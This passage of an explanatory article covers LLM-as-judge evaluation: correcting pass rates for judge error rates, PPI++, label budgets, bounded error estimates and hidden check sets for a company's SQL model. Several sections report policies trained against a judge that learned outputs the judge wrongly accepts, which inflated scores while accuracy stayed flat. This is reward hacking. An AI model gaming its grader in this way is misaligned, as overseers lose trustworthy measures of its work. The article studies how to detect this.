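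This shows that a cheaper judge can replace an expensive one, but not that either is right. GPT-6.1 Sol reported made-up claims in 39% of one coach's responses, while the other judges reported them in 4.5% to 20%. Across both coaches, it made 39 reports that no other judge supported. These may be false positives, or they may identify real errors that the other judges missed. A majority vote would discard them either way. No dental expert has graded the responses, so nobody knows which explanation is right.

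*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. It tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, and three ordinary language models. All five judged 5,003 cases from seven benchmarks with human labels.

The researchers looked at the cases where a decision model was wrong and most confident. For TypeSafe's model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would have matched, because each criterion has only a few possible verdicts. For the second model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated the mistakes too.

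Some of these disagreements with human raters may be differences in convention rather than mistakes. On most of the benchmarks with graded scales, the judges gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten rules. On one set of assistant replies, always guessing the same mark matched the human mark 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did. But even if the differences are only conventions, a developer who needs to match the human verdict still has a problem, because the judges would agree with each other on a different one.

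Adding a second judge gained little accuracy. The researchers sent a language model the cases where a decision model was least certain. Even when they used the right answers to choose which cases to send, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's. Sending only some cases to a language model can still save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

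Statistics from educational testing can mislead when used in place of gold labels to test a judge. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test or checklist rank the responses. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts, which contained no errors. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

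The gold labels showed that the judge credited 10.4% of the points that answers had left out but missed only 0.1% of the points they had made. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five items might prevent many of them.

### From pass rate to accuracy

Once the company has some labels, it can estimate the judge's two error rates and use them to correct the pass rate. With c for the policy's true accuracy, t for the judge's true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate, the earlier formula for the pass rate becomes

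$$p = ct + (1-c)f$$

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = c(t − f), and therefore

$$c = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Zhou's figures for Qwen3-4B before training show the correction working. The estimate is

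$$\frac{0.716-0.651}{0.964-0.651} = \frac{0.065}{0.313} \approx 0.21$$

which matches the policy's true accuracy of 20.9%.

The uncorrected pass rate can also be too low, because a judge that rejects some correct answers will underestimate a very accurate policy. The two kinds of error cancel out when the policy's accuracy is f/(f + 1 − t), which is about 95% for this judge. Below that accuracy, the pass rate is too high.

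### Old error rates after training

After training, the judge's pass rate was 93.8%. If the company had kept the old error rates, it would have calculated

$$\frac{0.938-0.651}{0.313} \approx 0.92$$

The policy's true accuracy was 0.20, so the corrected estimate of 0.92 is almost as wrong as the raw pass rate, and the correction makes it look more trustworthy. An estimate above 1 or below 0 would have revealed the error, but 0.92 is a plausible accuracy.

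The correction can still work when the policy's accuracy changes. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it stayed unbiased when the labelled answers were much more or less accurate than the answers under test, while several other methods did not. But it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and training against the judge can change them, as it did in Zhou's experiment. The company therefore has to remeasure the error rates whenever the policy changes.

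Even error rates measured again after training wouldn't have helped much here. By then, the judge accepted correct answers only 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Estimating accuracy from the pass rate requires dividing by that gap, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 17 points in the estimated accuracy.

The same problem affects comparisons between models, including comparisons between a policy and its earlier self. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what each method estimated from this judge's verdicts:

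| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. It accepted Gemma's correct answers only about 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' pass rates with the same error rates made the comparison even more misleading than the raw pass rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the only method that ranked the two models correctly, though its interval narrowly missed the true difference.

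In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates for them weren't clearly different. Using the same error rates for both models still produced a false lead of 8.9 points for Qwen. A developer can't safely reuse one model's error rates for another just because a small test found no difference.

### How many labels are enough?

The uncertainty in a corrected estimate comes from the pass rate and from the two error rates. If the judge has scored N unlabelled outputs, and experts have labelled n₁ correct outputs and n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

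$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + \dfrac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0} + \dfrac{c^2\, t(1-t)}{n_1}}{(t-f)^2}$$

Scoring outputs with the judge is cheap, and the first term almost disappears when the judge scores many thousands of them. The other two terms shrink only with more labels. Because of the division by (t − f)², halving the gap between the two rates doubles the width of the interval, and the company then needs four times as many labels to restore the original width.

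How the labels divide between correct and wrong outputs also matters. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each, estimating the error rates, and then choosing the split

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-t}}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs, 30% of wrong ones and 50% of outputs overall. With a budget of 200 labels, about 127 would go to wrong outputs and 73 to correct ones under the rule. An expert has to check an output to find out whether it is correct, so the company can't fix this split exactly without some extra labelling.

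The correction ignores an obvious piece of information. If the expert labels a random sample of the policy's current queries, the share that are correct is already an estimate of its accuracy. PPI++, the last method in Fiedler's comparison, starts from that share and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$c = c_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose 60% of the labelled queries are correct, and the judge accepts 70% of them but only 66% of the policy's other queries. The labelled sample is then probably slightly too easy. If λ is 0.5, the estimate falls by half of that 4-point gap, from 60% to 58%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that can't tell correct queries from incorrect ones gets a λ near zero and does little harm.

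The table shows roughly how many labels each approach needs for a 95% interval of ±5 points when the policy is right about 20% of the time. (The figures follow from formulas in the papers, assuming random labels and an unlimited number of unlabelled outputs.)

| Judge | Gap between the two rates, in points | Labels, if used only to correct the pass rate | Labels, if they also count as a direct sample |
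|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | None | Not possible | 250 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 31 | 2,900 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 6 | 33,000 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without the gold answer | 58 | 550 | 170 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving each problem itself | 96 | 26 | 24 |

The last row is too optimistic, because 26 outputs would include only about five correct ones and the formulas are unreliable for such small samples. Still, a weak judge saves almost no labels, and using labels only to correct its pass rate is far worse than not using the judge.

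Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a threshold for when correcting the pass rate beats labelling outputs directly. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, the correction can win only if the judge is right on at least 85% of each. At 90%, the correction wins only when the policy's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested met the threshold on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot replies, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

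### When the error rates are known only within bounds

A company may not know the judge's exact error rates but still be confident that they fall within certain limits. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of all answers, including 90% to 100% of the correct ones and at most 5% of the wrong ones. The correction then puts the policy's accuracy between 58% and 67%. With a poor judge, the range can be too wide to be of much use. If the pass rate is 71.6% and the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 47%.

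*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into a statistical method. The method doesn't require known error rates, but it does need a small labelled set to calculate the limits. For example, if the judge accepted 13 of 20 wrong queries, the method would restrict the false-positive rate to between about 52% and 75%. More labels would narrow the range.

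The method then looks for the accuracy and error rates that best explain everything the company has observed. Among the labelled queries, suppose that a₁ are correct and accepted, a₀ are correct and rejected, b₁ are wrong and accepted, and b₀ are wrong and rejected. Of the unlabelled queries, the judge accepts u₁ and rejects u₀. The method chooses c, t and f to maximise

$$\begin{aligned} &a_1\log(ct) + a_0\log\big(c(1-t)\big) + b_1\log\big((1-c)f\big) \\ &+ b_0\log\big((1-c)(1-f)\big) + u_1\log p + u_0\log(1-p) \end{aligned}$$

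while keeping t and f within their limits. As before, p is ct + (1 − c)f. The limits stop the method from settling on implausible error rates just because they fit a handful of labels.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

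Wrong limits introduce an error that scoring more outputs won't remove. A mistake about the true-positive rate matters more when most of the policy's outputs are correct, and a mistake about the false-positive rate matters more when most are wrong. The limits also go out of date. If the company reused limits of 52% to 75% after a training run like Zhou's, the limits would exclude the new false-positive rate of 90.6%. The method reduces the number of fresh labels the company needs, but it still requires some.

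### Checking the judge during and after training

It makes more sense for the company to pay experts to write gold queries than to judge individual outputs, because a gold query can be used to check every query that any later policy writes for the same question, while a verdict covers only one output. With about 300 gold queries, the company can use execution match to measure each new policy's accuracy to within about 5 points and remeasure the judge's error rates at the same time.

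These queries form a hidden check set, which the company never shows to the policy or the judge. The questions should be a random sample of what staff ask, and a second expert should check the queries, because many gold queries in BIRD turned out to be wrong. In his programming experiment, Zhou used a program to confirm that no hidden test had leaked into the judge's prompts. The company should also avoid using the set to choose among many prompts or versions of the policy, since the highest score may be partly due to luck.

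The error rates will be less precise than the accuracy. If the policy answers 70% of the 300 questions correctly, only 90 of its queries are wrong. A false-positive rate of 30% then has a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Sampling several queries per question helps only a little, because queries for the same question tend to share mistakes.

Before training begins, the company can calculate the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which is f(1 − c). Zhou proposes this share as a warning of how badly the judge's scores will inflate. The measure identified some of the safer settings, but it isn't reliable. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest share (0.30) but ended with the second-largest gap between pass rate and accuracy (62 points).

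The company should stop training if the judge's pass rate rises but accuracy on the check set doesn't. A change in output length is another reason to look more closely. In the three Gemma runs where the judge's scores inflated, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. It stayed at 12–23% in the two runs where the scores didn't inflate. Outputs can also get shorter, as the wrong answers that fooled Qwen3-4B did.

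Once the model is in use, staff will ask new questions that have no gold queries. A judge that takes little compute can score every query and pass the ones it rejects to an analyst. The analyst also needs to check a random sample of the accepted queries, because reviewing only the rejected ones would never reveal a wrong query that the judge accepts. If the questions change, for example because the company adds a new product line, the check set needs new questions.

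### Choosing how to use the judge

The table applies the evidence so far to five kinds of task. The company's database belongs in the first row. The entries are rules of thumb, because nobody has compared them directly. In the second column, "most" means most outputs of the current policy on a recent labelled sample. Expert labels are worth buying for any judge used in training, so the last column shows where to spend the money.

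| Kind of task and useful checks | Train on the judge | Only monitor with it | Pay for expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executable**, such as SQL or code. Run the output, compare results across samples, and solve the task a second way. | When its verdict depends on the result and it rejects most wrong outputs that run | When it only reads the code, or can only tell whether the code runs | Once, for a few hundred gold queries or sets of tests that can check every later policy |
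| **Solvable by the judge**, such as short maths problems. Make the judge commit to its own answer first. | When it solves most of the questions that the policy gets wrong | When it often gives the same wrong answers as the policy | For gold answers to a random sample, including enough hard questions to measure shared mistakes |
| **Grounded in a source**, such as summaries. Show the judge the source, plant errors, and check its reasons. | When it catches most real errors and another reward stops the policy from simply saying less | When documents are long or it raises many false alarms | For new outputs whenever the policy or the type of document changes |
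| **Open-ended**, such as advice or creative writing. Swap the order of answers and write the rubric before seeing them. | In short runs, with people reading the outputs throughout | When its scores rise but people don't prefer the new outputs | For a fresh sample from each new policy, because old verdicts don't cover new outputs |
| **None of these**, such as specialist questions that the judge can't answer or look up. | Not without expert answers to compare against | When experts have measured its error rates and it only chooses which outputs they review first | From the start, for both the reward and the check set |
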